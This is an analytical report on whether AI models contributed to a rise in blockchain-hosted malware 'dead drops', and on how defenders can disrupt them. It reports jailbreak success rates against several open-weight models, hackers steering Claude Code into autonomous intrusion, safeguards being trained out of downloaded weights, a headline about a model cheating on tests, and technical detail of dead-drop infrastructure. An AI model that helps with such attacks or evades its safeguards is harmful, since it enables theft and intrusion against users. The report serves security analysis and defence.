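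It would also be more accurate to say that users can remove the models' restrictions on malicious code than that the models have "no restrictions." Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency scammer who asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to help disguise malware. When Claude declined, the scammer switched to Kimi K2.7, a later Moonshot model. Kimi also resisted parts of the work, and Rapid7 couldn't confirm whether it eventually complied. However, someone with a private copy of an open-weight model can train that resistance out of it.

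The Chinese models also lag behind American ones at hacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a UK-US study, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The Chinese models could still have contributed to the rise, because storing a server address in a smart contract is much easier than breaking into a computer. But if the task is that easy, older models could probably do it too, which makes the July releases less important.

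### What the timing shows

Eric Jardine of Chainalysis told Cointelegraph that the company had found a "clear point-in-time association" but couldn't prove that the attackers had used the models. His account is fair to the evidence and more cautious than much of the coverage. International Business Times, for example, stated in the headline of *Hackers Are Hiding More Malware Instructions On Blockchains* (2026) that AI "has helped drive" the surge.

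This association means only that the rise came after the models' release. Anything else that began in mid-2025 is associated with the rise in the same way. The comparison with the release date also adds little to the ordinary annual figure of 420%, which is calculated without reference to AI.

Monthly totals could show when the rise began, which two averages can't. If writes stayed flat until July 2025 and then climbed, the timing would favour a cause that started in July. If they started climbing in April, or stayed flat until November, another cause would be more likely. Hackers would need time to try a new model, build something with it and use it, so a jump in the week of its release would be evidence against AI as the cause.

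The match in timing between the July models and the rise in malicious writes would be fairly impressive if Chainalysis's analysts had predicted the rise before checking for it. It would mean much less if they noticed the rise first and then looked for an event that might explain it, because AI companies released several important models in 2025. Jardine's statement doesn't make clear which of these happened.

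### Hackers who started earlier

Two of the best-documented groups began using the technique before the July 2025 models came out. Magee and colleagues have tracked the criminal group UNC5142 since late 2023, and UNC5342 started using it in February 2025. Both groups also seem to have moved to more complicated designs before the models' release.

Hackers therefore didn't need the July models to start using dead drops, or even to build an elaborate one. The models also couldn't have saved them much effort in writing data to the blockchain, which a short, ordinary script can automate.

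However, the early adopters don't rule out a later effect from AI. UNC5342 could have set up its first dead drop without AI and then used AI to run several more. It could also have used an older model from the start.

Who the hackers were is a bigger problem for the argument about expertise. If AI mainly replaces skill, it should help amateurs most, but the published shares suggest that state-backed groups, which already had capable programmers, made roughly 70% to 80% of the additional writes. On the same assumptions, criminals' writes less than doubled. A better version of the argument would be that AI saved time for hackers who were already skilled.

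### Where AI could save time

One way AI likely helped attackers is by disguising code. Antivirus companies learn to recognise a malicious program, so its developer has to keep changing its code without changing what it does. The scammer in Rapid7's investigation wanted Claude and Kimi to do this tedious work, and planned to disguise a fake wallet app for Windows first, then for macOS.

AI can also help build the software that runs an operation. The same scammer used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for the system's server-side parts, and used AI tools to modify phishing infrastructure. Someone who rents out dead drops could use a model to build a control panel that lets each customer change a server address.

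AI might also let a hacker run more operations at once. Panwar, of the security company CloudSEK, describes a Chinese-speaking operator who used a group of commercial and open-source AI coding agents to run two hacking campaigns in parallel. One attacked vulnerable systems across the internet, and the other tried to steal from cryptocurrency organisations.

Attackers could also use AI to translate malware between programming languages. Lawfare describes SilkParasite, a group whose seven remote-control programs use languages including C++, Go and JavaScript. Building such a collection by hand takes a lot of work, but language models are good at translating code.

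These savings wouldn't all affect Chainalysis's count in the same way. When attackers store a complete program on a blockchain, they must write to it at least once for each newly disguised version. UNC5342 often replaced the payload in its contract, so producing a new version every day with a model could raise the count without any new infections. A new campaign with its own pointer would raise it too. But if a model helped the group write more convincing messages to job applicants, it might gain more victims without raising the count, because every infected device can read the same contract.

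The number of blockchain writes is a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that Unit 42 found only 12 of 405 AI-linked malware samples on devices in real use. If dead drops follow the same pattern, AI could be increasing the number of writes much more than the number of victims.

### Other explanations

The published dates best fit the explanation that a few state-backed groups adopted the technique and then updated their dead drops often. According to 채, state-linked groups accounted for a negligible share of new activity in early 2024 and most of it by the second quarter of 2026. UNC5342 started using the technique between those dates, and its June 2025 design needs more writes for each update.

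This explanation is incomplete. UNC5342's three-blockchain operation was too small in 2025 to explain much of the increase, so most of the increase must have come from other operations or from 2026. Knowing who made the writes also doesn't fully explain why they made so many more, and AI could be part of the reason.

Some hackers may have copied methods described in published reports. Magee and colleagues published their account of UNC5142 on 16 October 2025, and Google's report on UNC5342 came out the same month. These reports, which both described methods that worked, appeared too late to cause any growth between July and September but could have contributed afterwards. Researchers had first disclosed the use of smart contracts in October 2023, but publicity alone didn't produce a quick surge then, and the average was still only two writes a day before the middle of 2025. A technique that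 had worked for a state-backed group may have been more tempting to copy.

Takedowns and blocking of ordinary servers also give attackers a reason to switch, as they did for ClearFake's operators in 2023. The timing could fit the later rise too. In May 2025, Microsoft and law enforcement agencies seized many domains belonging to Lumma, a popular password stealer, and criminals who lost servers had a good reason to look for something more durable by July. But this would mainly explain growth among criminals, who seem to have made a minority of the additional writes.

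If criminals' writes rose from 2.06 to 3.7 a day, malware rental can likewise explain at most about 1.6 of the nine extra daily writes, unless state-backed groups were also customers. Neither Chainalysis's summary nor the press coverage gives a start date for the rental business on Polygon.

It is harder to tell when detection improved. Recorded Future says it "significantly expanded" its tracking of malicious infrastructure in 2025, covering more malware families and improving its detection methods. If Chainalysis did something similar, its count would have grown even if malicious activity had not. Better detection probably explains some of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it, because activity discovered late also raises the average for the earlier period.

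Several of these causes could have acted together, and AI could have strengthened some of them. A hacker who read Google's report in October 2025 might have asked a model to reproduce the method. Both the report and the model would then have contributed, so it would make little sense to attribute the whole increase to either one.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Monthly counts of writes by each group would be the simplest new evidence. Chainalysis must already have most of this data, since it has published a daily average and the groups' shares. A general improvement in AI would be a more likely explanation if dozens of unrelated groups started in the same few months than if one group's move to a new design accounted for most of the rise.

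Analysts could also look for traces of AI in the malware itself. *AI Wrote This Malware* (Tyagi, 2026) examines a "vibe-coded" campaign, in which the developer had AI write the code from instructions in ordinary language. Such code may contain long explanatory comments or leftover text from a model's reply. Attackers can't delete the programs they have stored on a blockchain, so researchers could compare programs from before and after July 2025 without depending on the samples antivirus companies happened to keep.

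These traces can be missing or misleading. A developer can remove the comments, and disguising the code often removes them too. Some people also write tidy, heavily commented code without AI. Even a clear trace usually wouldn't show whether the model was Chinese or American.

Hackers' own records are more informative because they can show which model someone used, for what and when. Rapid7 and Panwar both found such records in folders the operators had left open to the internet. The scammer Rapid7 found used Claude first and tried Kimi only after Claude declined. If people who build dead drops behave the same way, the Chinese models may be mainly a fallback, and some of AI's contribution would come from American models that Chainalysis doesn't mention. But neither operator is known to have used a dead drop. Careless hackers are also more likely to expose their files, so these records may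 not show how state-backed groups typically use AI.

Another test is to count dead drops on ordinary websites, such as Telegram channels and GitHub pages. AI should make these easier to build too. If they also increased fivefold after July 2025, the cause would probably be something that helps malware developers in general, which could be AI. If only blockchain dead drops increased, takedowns or imitation would seem more likely causes. That result wouldn't rule out AI, though, because AI might help more with smart contracts, which fewer programmers understand, than with Telegram posts.

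Nobody seems to have published that comparison. The nearest figures are for ordinary domains. DomainTools' *Chinese Malware Delivery Domains Part IV* follows one malware network, whose operator created about 560 domains a month between January and May 2025 (2,800 in total) and a little over 300 a month between May and November (about 1,900 in total). So at least one large operation created domains more slowly while the new models were spreading. But one network can't represent all attackers, and this operator may have needed fewer domains for reasons unrelated to AI.

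The most direct test would be whether each group's writes increased after it began using AI. The Taiwanese research company TeamT5 has made a rough comparison like this for Chinese state-affiliated hackers. According to OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, those groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malware. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, but it found that DeepSeek's were popular.

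A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because a group that receives more money or staff may adopt AI and attack more people at the same time. Including similar groups that hadn't adopted AI would help. Chainalysis could supply the number of blockchain writes for each group, but the adoption dates would have to come from investigators who have seen the hackers' files or from AI companies that have caught them using a model. AI companies have no such records for models that hackers run privately, so it would be hardest to find out when the hackers who matter most to Chainalysis's argument adopted AI.

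## What does other evidence show about attackers' use of AI?

Evidence independent of Chainalysis's count shows that attackers use AI to write malware. In 2026, one group of researchers examined captured malware and another examined the accounts of people caught misusing an AI model.

### Malware samples linked to AI

Kovacs's reported figure of only 12 AI-linked samples out of 405 on devices in real use comes from Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). The low count is weak evidence of how well AI works for criminals.

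Unit 42 collected the samples from its parent company's malware-testing service, from published research and from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files. Unit 42 counted a sample as AI-linked if AI was part of how the malware worked, how attackers delivered it or how they branded it. The collection therefore included both ransomware that relies on a language model and ordinary cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename.

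Unit 42 then looked for the 405 files in records from devices that run Palo Alto Networks' security software. Most of the files missing from those records were demonstration programs (the largest group), copies that companies had uploaded to test their own defences, or conventional malware with AI branding. Some demonstration ransomware listed a payment address from Bitcoin's first block, and nobody can recover money sent there.

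The 3% figure isn't a success rate, because people who write demonstrations aren't trying to infect anyone. The data therefore don't support the second half of Kovacs's headline, that AI speeds up malware development but "Not Its Success Rate". A fair test would compare AI-written and conventional malware that criminals had tried to use. Unit 42 didn't report what share of conventional samples from the same sources would appear in its records, and that share might be just as low.

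The study's data are also older than its title suggests. The device records run from December 2024 to June 2025, ending just before the July 2025 models came out, so they can't show whether criminals used more AI-written malware afterwards. The study would count a program that first appeared in 2026 as missing, even if it had infected thousands of people's devices.

The 12 are files, and a single file can reach many victims. One of them, a fake recipe-finding app, reached more than 50 organisations and set off about 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 reports that Palo Alto's software blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. But Palo Alto sells that software, and the records don't cover anyone without it, such as a developer who ran a fake coding test on an unprotected home computer.

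The collection also omits malware whose link to AI nobody noticed. Such links can be uncertain, as with the FunkSec ransomware, the most common family among the 12. Researchers think a language model partly wrote it, and Unit 42 regards its seven versions in six days as a further sign of AI help. But programmers often rebuild their software several times a day without AI.

On 12 November 2026, Unit 42 reported more serious use, saying that attackers had used autonomous AI to target the semiconductor, defence and civil society sectors.

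### Accounts banned by Anthropic

Anthropic's data fit the period of the rise much better. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods.

They found that 560 of the accounts, or 67%, had used Claude to develop malware. About 65% had sought help disguising files or information, the same tedious work that the scammer in Rapid7's investigation wanted to hand over. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used Claude for "lateral movement", or getting from one computer to others on the same network.

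The 67% is a share of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, and everyone in that sample used AI, so it doesn't measure how many hackers use AI. The share among all banned accounts may be different, because Guru and colleagues chose these 832 for having enough detail to analyse, and someone who spends weeks building malware leaves more detail than someone who asks a few questions. The sample also excludes hackers whom Anthropic never caught.

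In the second half of the year, Guru and colleagues saw more specialised hackers using models to build C2 infrastructure and remote-control programs. This is the finding closest to blockchain dead drops, but they don't say how many of these hackers there were or whether any of the infrastructure used a blockchain.

They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. The share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The score adds together points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. An account can score highly without a known victim, so the increase doesn't show that more attacks succeeded. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

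Over the same period, use of Claude to develop attack tools fell by 12%, while its use to find valid accounts on compromised systems rose by 8.9%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) interprets changes like these as a move towards using AI later in an attack. But some hackers may have started using private models to write malware, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

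The study offers some support for Chainalysis's argument that AI reduces the need for expertise. According to Anthropic, the least skilled users tried about 16 different methods on average, surprisingly close to the average of about 20 for the most skilled. But there is no comparable figure from before language models, and trying a method is easier than using it well.

Skilled attackers also used Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored spying campaign in which hackers had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, into running commands, stealing passwords and choosing its next steps. People stepped in only at a few key moments. The hackers used an American service even though its owner could watch them.

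Claude is a closed model, available only through services that Anthropic or its partners control. The misuse on all 832 accounts therefore didn't require an open-weight model.

### Do Chinese models have "no restrictions"?

Tests show that several Chinese models refuse requests for malicious code, although Chainalysis said the Chinese models had "no restrictions on generating malicious code", according to Claims Journal. The test results depend heavily on whether the person asking states a criminal purpose, tries to get around a refusal, or presents the work as a technical task.

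The most useful tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US government's standards agency. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI gave the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, including some to develop payloads and evade security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them.

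DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better still on direct requests. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that it blocked 100% of harmful requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons such as chemical and biological ones.

These refusals often fail against a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Low-skilled attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the subject. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in September 2025 an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models on harmful requests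 that included phishing and malware.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, is also open-weight. NIST gives a single rate of 8% for the American models, so the rate for gpt-oss may have been higher or lower. But if it was close to that, the weak refusals came from how DeepSeek trained its models, not simply from releasing them for download.

GLM-5.2 was harder to jailbreak than the DeepSeek models. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks, and even with the most effective one, GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious requests. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. Hackers may have found better methods, though. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites a security consultant who said people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak.

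Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never succeeded against safeguarded versions of Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

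Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai delayed the public release by about two weeks to strengthen the safeguards and complete security assessments. An AI governance researcher told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of a model's files.

### Technical tasks without a stated criminal purpose

The Chinese models refused far less when testers gave them a technical task instead of an openly criminal request. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks in developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Safeguards also failed to stop Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 from attempting offensive cyber work in a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

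The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and a hosted model, Claude Opus 4.7, on offensive cyber tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

An AI model may agree to carry out an attack and still fail. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several steps that depended on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the attacks but completed only three at least once. This was still Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of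 ten attacks in a similar but not identical assessment.

Building a blockchain dead drop is much easier than these attacks, and legitimate developers routinely write similar contracts and lookup programs. Even a model with strict safeguards would have little reason to refuse to write them, unless the user explained what the stored text was for. Restrictions matter more for the rest of the malware, such as code that steals passwords or hides from antivirus software.

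Most of these models also came out too late to explain the rise. Chainalysis's data seem to end in June 2026, about two weeks after GLM-5.2 was released and before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were. R1-0528, a May 2025 update to DeepSeek's R1, fits the timing best, and its 94% rate under a jailbreak makes "no restrictions" an understandable exaggeration. None of these tests covers Kimi K2 or Qwen3-Coder, the two well-known models from July 2025.

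### Hosted and downloaded models

Refusal tests understate the risk from an open-weight model, because someone who can modify a downloaded copy doesn't need a jailbreak. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because they measure only how easily a person could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts.

Besides closing abusers' accounts, a company that hosts a model can improve its safeguards when someone finds a weakness, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the model's files, because people can copy the files and run the model with the control and privacy that Vitaly Kamluk described to Bloomberg.

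Z.ai planned to limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. It can enforce that limit on its own service, but not on copies that other people run.

Companies that host models don't stop every attacker, however. Anthropic banned the 832 accounts only after their owners had used Claude, and a banned user can try to open another account. Using an open-weight model doesn't guarantee complete privacy either, because the largest ones need expensive hardware, and a hacker who rents access instead may expose the requests to the provider.

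Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The savings could matter to a criminal running many attacks at once, but would hardly matter to someone who needs one short script for a dead drop.

AI companies have no records of private use, so the larger number of documented cases involving Claude and the lack of cases involving private models are poor evidence that hackers prefer Claude or avoid private models.

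### Defenders use open-weight models too

Defenders have many of the same reasons to choose open-weight models. An investigator may need to examine stolen documents or a client's network records without sending them to an outside company. AISI lists as benefits that users can host these models privately and adapt them, and that a provider can't change or retire them. The software company Graphistry told Axios that, of the open-weight models it had tested, GLM-5.2 was the first it would recommend for cybersecurity work close to the level of the leading models.

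Refusals by AI models can obstruct defenders as well as attackers, because analysing malware and testing a network involve many of the same tasks as an attack. In the opinion article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) argues that closed models aren't inherently safer, using the example of an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

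Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders, although they criticise its weak safeguards. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders outside such a programme must wait for access or use something else.

Early access helps defenders only while attackers lack an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. NIST later put GLM-5.3's lag at about four months, according to AsiaOne.

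### AI use by the groups in the Chainalysis report

The clearest example with a Russian connection is AI-generated decoy code that Google found in malware it links to suspected "Russia-nexus" hackers. Decoy code does nothing useful for the attack but makes the program harder to analyse, so AI helped disguise this malware. In its summary, Google doesn't connect the malware to a dead drop, and these hackers aren't necessarily the Russian-speaking criminals who rent out malware on Polygon.

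The forum discussions that Axios reported are weaker evidence. They show that Russian-speaking hackers were interested in GLM-5.2, but people can discuss a jailbreak without using the model to build anything. The discussions also took place around the time Chainalysis's data seem to end.

The two large studies don't show whether North Korean or Iranian attackers used AI. Guru and colleagues anonymised their data, so readers can't tell whether UNC5342 or an Iranian group was behind any of the 832 accounts. Unit 42 doesn't name a government behind any of the 12 samples. Neither study reports how many of its cases involved a blockchain dead drop.

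Anthropic could investigate this further by searching its existing records of the banned accounts for requests to store or read server addresses on a blockchain. It could then compare any wallet or contract addresses in those requests with the ones Google and Ransom-ISAC have published. A match would directly connect an AI model to a known dead drop, although the model would be Claude, not a Chinese one.

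## Can blockchain dead drops be blocked, removed or traced?

Defenders can't delete the instructions that attackers store on a large public blockchain, but they can disrupt a campaign that relies on them. Chainalysis's phrase "nearly impossible to seize or take down" applies only to the stored instructions. The campaign also needs a way to infect devices, a route from each device to the blockchain and, usually, an ordinary server to collect what the malware steals. Defenders can interfere with each of these.

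### The GlassWorm takedown

The best test so far is GlassWorm, the worm that finds its server through Solana memos. In May 2026, the security company CrowdStrike, Google and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation cut the worm's operators off from their infected machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike, Google Take Down Glassworm Botnet* reports that the operators could also no longer deliver new payloads.

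The operators had prepared for a takedown. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*, the malware could get its directions from Solana, the file-sharing network BitTorrent, the titles of Google Calendar events, or straight from a server. The partners disrupted all four channels at once because the operators could have rebuilt quickly through any left open. According to iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*, CrowdStrike declined to explain exactly how it had dealt with BitTorrent.

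The Solana record seems to have survived. In a guide published months later, Netskope showed readers how to decode a server link from a GlassWorm wallet. Such a link is useless to the operators once the server is offline. But if they still have the wallet's key, they can post a new address, and any device that still runs the malware could find it. So a takedown can work against a blockchain dead drop, but defenders may have to repeat it until owners remove the malware from their devices.

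### Companies that can refuse a request

The strongest argument that these campaigns can be stopped comes from Kojusner and colleagues at Google, who pointed out that UNC5142 and UNC5342 were both "using permissioned services to interact with permissionless blockchains". Anyone can write to the blockchain, but the malware reads it through an access provider, a company that can monitor its traffic, suspend accounts or refuse requests.

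Suspending an account achieves little if the attacker can easily open another. UNC5342's malware used a free key that one provider offers to developers for testing, so cancelling the key would also have inconvenienced those developers. Providers can respond more precisely by refusing all requests for the attackers' contract or wallet. Few people other than researchers have a legitimate reason to read a contract that only stores malware.

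The attackers can create a new contract within minutes, but the loaders they have already installed will keep looking for the old one. Randall, Hardaker and colleagues call this the "sunk cost" problem in *The Challenges of Blockchain-Based Naming Systems for Malware Defenders* (2022). Infected machines become useless to an attacker who can no longer reach them. The problem is smaller for a campaign that runs on hacked websites, because attackers who still have access to a site can edit its script.

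When Google contacted the providers, some acted quickly against the malicious activity, but several others didn't respond. Kojusner and colleagues warn that this indifference could encourage more attackers to use the technique. They don't name the providers or say how many acted and how many didn't respond. Some websites for browsing blockchains put warning labels on malicious contracts, but malware can still read those contracts.

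A provider that ignores a request may still have to obey a court order. Randall and colleagues note that US courts can issue warrants and restraining orders against domain registrars, and that the same powers could apply to companies that look up blockchain records. Such orders work only if the company operates in a country where the authorities will cooperate.

### Switching between providers

Attackers can protect themselves against a refusal by listing several providers in the malware. ChainDrop listed three. VMRay analysed a backdoor called LoaderOnNet that had 11 web addresses for reading Polygon. The malware could still get its instructions if only one of them worked.

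One company can run several of those addresses. *ClearFake 2026* (McEoin, 2026) lists seven access points that ClearFake has used to read BNB Smart Chain's test network. Four are on domains named after Binance or BNB Chain, the exchange and the project most closely associated with the blockchain. Three other companies appear to run the rest. If the list is complete, about four organisations could have cut the hacked websites off from ClearFake's contracts by refusing to return them.

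Two older cases suggest how such an effort might go. Both involved services that looked up domain names stored on blockchains, a job much like that of an access provider:

- **OpenNIC** is a network of servers run by volunteers. In June 2019, they voted to stop looking up Namecoin names. Malware had been using their servers, and security organisations had started to block them, which was causing trouble for the volunteers. Nobody had ordered them to stop.
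- **BDNS** lost seven domain names and a server in a takedown attempt in spring 2021. It kept working for a while through its other addresses and moved some equipment to a Swedish host that promised to resist pressure. By August 2022, none of its published addresses worked.

Randall and colleagues concluded from the BDNS case that defenders should find all of a service's addresses and shut them down together, as CrowdStrike and its partners later did with GlassWorm's channels. The OpenNIC case suggests that an unresponsive provider might change its mind if its ordinary customers began to lose access. However, security companies could block OpenNIC with little disruption because few people depended on it, whereas many more depend on the large access providers of 2026.

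### Reading a blockchain without a provider

Malware could avoid access providers by joining the blockchain's network itself. Running a full node is impractical for most attackers, but Randall and colleagues identified light clients as an easier option. A light client is a program that can fetch entries from a blockchain without storing the whole ledger or checking every transaction. It is designed for laptops and phones, so an attacker could reasonably include one in malware.

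A light client still has to find other computers on the network. It usually starts with a published list of "bootstrap nodes", which it contacts to find others. A company can block its own devices from reaching those nodes, but shutting them down for everyone would also stop legitimate new users from joining the blockchain. Volunteers run many of these nodes in different countries, and an attacker could supply the client with a different list.

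The malware that Google and Netskope describe still relies on providers, which are easier to use than light clients. If more providers refused malicious requests, attackers would have a reason to try light clients, so refusing requests could become less effective as more providers do it.

A very small blockchain such as Namecoin can in principle be altered, because anyone who controls more than half of its computing power can rewrite its recent history. In 2014, one group of Namecoin miners consistently controlled more than 60% of that power, and sometimes 75%. Randall and colleagues found no reports that the group had abused this power, but suggested that defenders could try to persuade or compel such a group to disable malicious names. The same approach would be impractical on Bitcoin or Ethereum, where it would also threaten other users' money.

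### The cost of blocking everything

A company can stop most of these lookups by blocking every known access provider, but cryptocurrency wallets, exchanges and developers use the same providers. The security company Reput.io checked several large providers against its own website reputation database, which rated all of them popular and legitimate (*Reputation Radar #21*, 2026). An ordinary list of dangerous websites therefore probably doesn't include them.

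Some lists include shared access points anyway. On 2 April 2026, an anonymous user found one for BNB Smart Chain's test network in the code of an infected website and reported it to ThreatFox, a public database of malicious addresses. The entry has a confidence level of 100%. The report may be right about the infection, but developers who have nothing to do with the attack also use the access point. A company that automatically blocks everything in the database would block those developers too.

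Few people would notice if a test network were blocked, because hardly anyone outside software development needs one. Netskope's *Malware on the Blockchain* (2026) recommends blocking all access points for BNB Smart Chain's test network, not just the one that attackers use most. VMRay advises companies to monitor access points for suspicious requests, or to block them if nobody at the company has a legitimate use for them. A dental clinic could probably block every blockchain without harm, but a cryptocurrency exchange couldn't operate if it did.

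A company that blocks the test network also protects only its own staff. Netskope counted more than 5,400 hacked websites, mostly belonging to small businesses such as clinics and plumbers, that made visitors' browsers read from that network. The block protects staff from all of them, but someone who visits one from home remains exposed unless the access providers refuse the request or the site's owner cleans it.

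### Telling malicious requests from ordinary ones

Companies that can't block access to blockchains need to pick out the malicious requests. Netskope recommends checking which program sent the request, which contract it tried to read and what the decoded response contains.

The program contacting the access provider is the easiest clue to use. There is little reason, for example, for an accountant's laptop to run a script that reads smart contracts. detection.fyi's *Potential Etherhiding C2 via Blockchain Connection* describes an alert that goes off when a script-running program or another suspicious process contacts an access provider. Under its instructions, the investigator first checks whether cryptocurrency software is expected on that computer.

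Netskope goes further with two rules that are too simple. It says that a request from a program other than a browser "confirms malware" and that the same request from a browser or wallet is benign. Blockchain developers, who are also UNC5342's main targets, routinely run their own scripts to read contracts. And on the 5,400 hacked websites that Netskope found, the malicious requests came from visitors' browsers.

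The contract is a better clue if researchers have already identified it as malicious, but they won't have identified a new one. The decoded answer is usually the most revealing clue. A wallet normally requests something like a coin balance, so an answer containing a server address or a program stands out. But some legitimate contracts also store web links, for example to digital artwork, and attackers may encrypt the answer, as LoaderOnNet's operators do. The three clues together are much stronger than any one of them.

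A company can see the contract and the answer only if it inspects the contents of its encrypted web traffic. Otherwise, its network records show little more than a connection to a reputable provider, though software on the device can still identify the program that made the connection.

Raghuprasad at Cisco Talos also recommends moving away from fixed lists of bad domains. He suggests watching for unusual blockchain requests and examining device memory, where malware often decodes its instructions without saving a file. As *Reputation Radar #21* summarises the advice, a company should learn what its developers' normal requests look like, then look for frequent automated requests and strangely encoded data. LoaderOnNet would be a good candidate for this kind of detection because it is set to check the blockchain every three minutes, or 480 times a day. Malware that uses the blockchain only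 as a backup would be much harder to catch this way.

Nobody seems to have published a measured detection rate for these methods. Netskope doesn't report how many malicious requests its checks catch or how often they flag legitimate software, and the summary of Talos's advice in *Reputation Radar #21* gives no such figures. The false alarm rate matters because a check that wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million legitimate daily requests would give a company's staff 1,000 false alarms to investigate every day.

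There is better evidence that the requests can help researchers find malware they would otherwise miss. VMRay's analysts looked for suspicious programs that had contacted access points on a public list. They found several known families and a new version of ZigCryptoStealer, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency. Their existing rules no longer recognised the new version, whose developers had moved from BNB Smart Chain's test network to the main one. The analysts also found two programs on Polygon that they hadn't seen before, including LoaderOnNet. McEoin used a similar search on a public website scanner to find sites infected with ClearFake. He warned that many of them had other infections too, so a visitor might see a different attack first.

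### Stopping the attack before or after the lookup

A company that prevents the infection doesn't have to detect the blockchain request. Kojusner and colleagues recommend that administrators use settings in Google's business version of Chrome to block downloads of program files, install browser updates automatically and turn on stronger warnings about dangerous websites. Staff then never have to update Chrome themselves, so they only need to remember that any page asking them to is a scam.

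Google calls the download block the "most direct and effective" defence. It would work well against ClearFake's original fake Chrome update, but UNC5142 had switched to persuading visitors to run a command themselves more than a year before Google published the advice. That command can fetch the malware outside the browser, where the browser's download settings may not apply, so a company would also need to limit which commands its staff can run or teach them never to paste one from a web page.

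Website owners can remove the script that starts the attack. In the campaign across 5,400 sites, Netskope found the script at the end of a legitimate JavaScript file or in a folder made to look like a plugin. Netskope recommends that owners check their sites' files for unexpected changes. Looking for a suspicious download link isn't enough, because the page may not contain one. Trend Micro notes that storing the payload in a contract defeats filters that look for its web address in the site's files.

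After malware has read a pointer, defenders can repeat the lookup and block the server it leads to. Sometimes they can block the server before the malware tries to contact it. In March, VMRay found a domain name in contracts by the creator of an earlier ZigCryptoStealer contract, and predicted that the attackers would use it. The newer version of the malware later received that domain from its contract.

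Attackers have also made this stage harder to detect. On some of the hacked websites, Netskope found a script that connected to the attackers' server using WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in browsers. Before a call, two browsers normally exchange connection details through another server, which defenders can detect. The attackers wrote both sides of that exchange into the script, so the browser connected straight to their server. Tools that inspect only web pages and downloads can miss such a connection, so Netskope advises companies to monitor other kinds of traffic too. But the script still contained the server's address, so anyone who decoded the script could block that address.

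### What investigators learn from the permanent record

Blockchain records are permanent, which protects the attackers' instructions from removal but also preserves evidence against them. Investigators can watch a contract for updates. They can also look for other activity by the same wallet, as they did with ClearFake, UNC5342 and the rented malware on Polygon.

One of the ClearFake contracts also provides useful evidence because the attackers wrote victims' public internet addresses to it. Trend Micro's *Smart Contracts for C2 IoC list* describes how they used this contract to confirm that a victim had run the malicious command. The script in the victim's browser kept checking the contract for the victim's address and removed the fake prompt once the address appeared.

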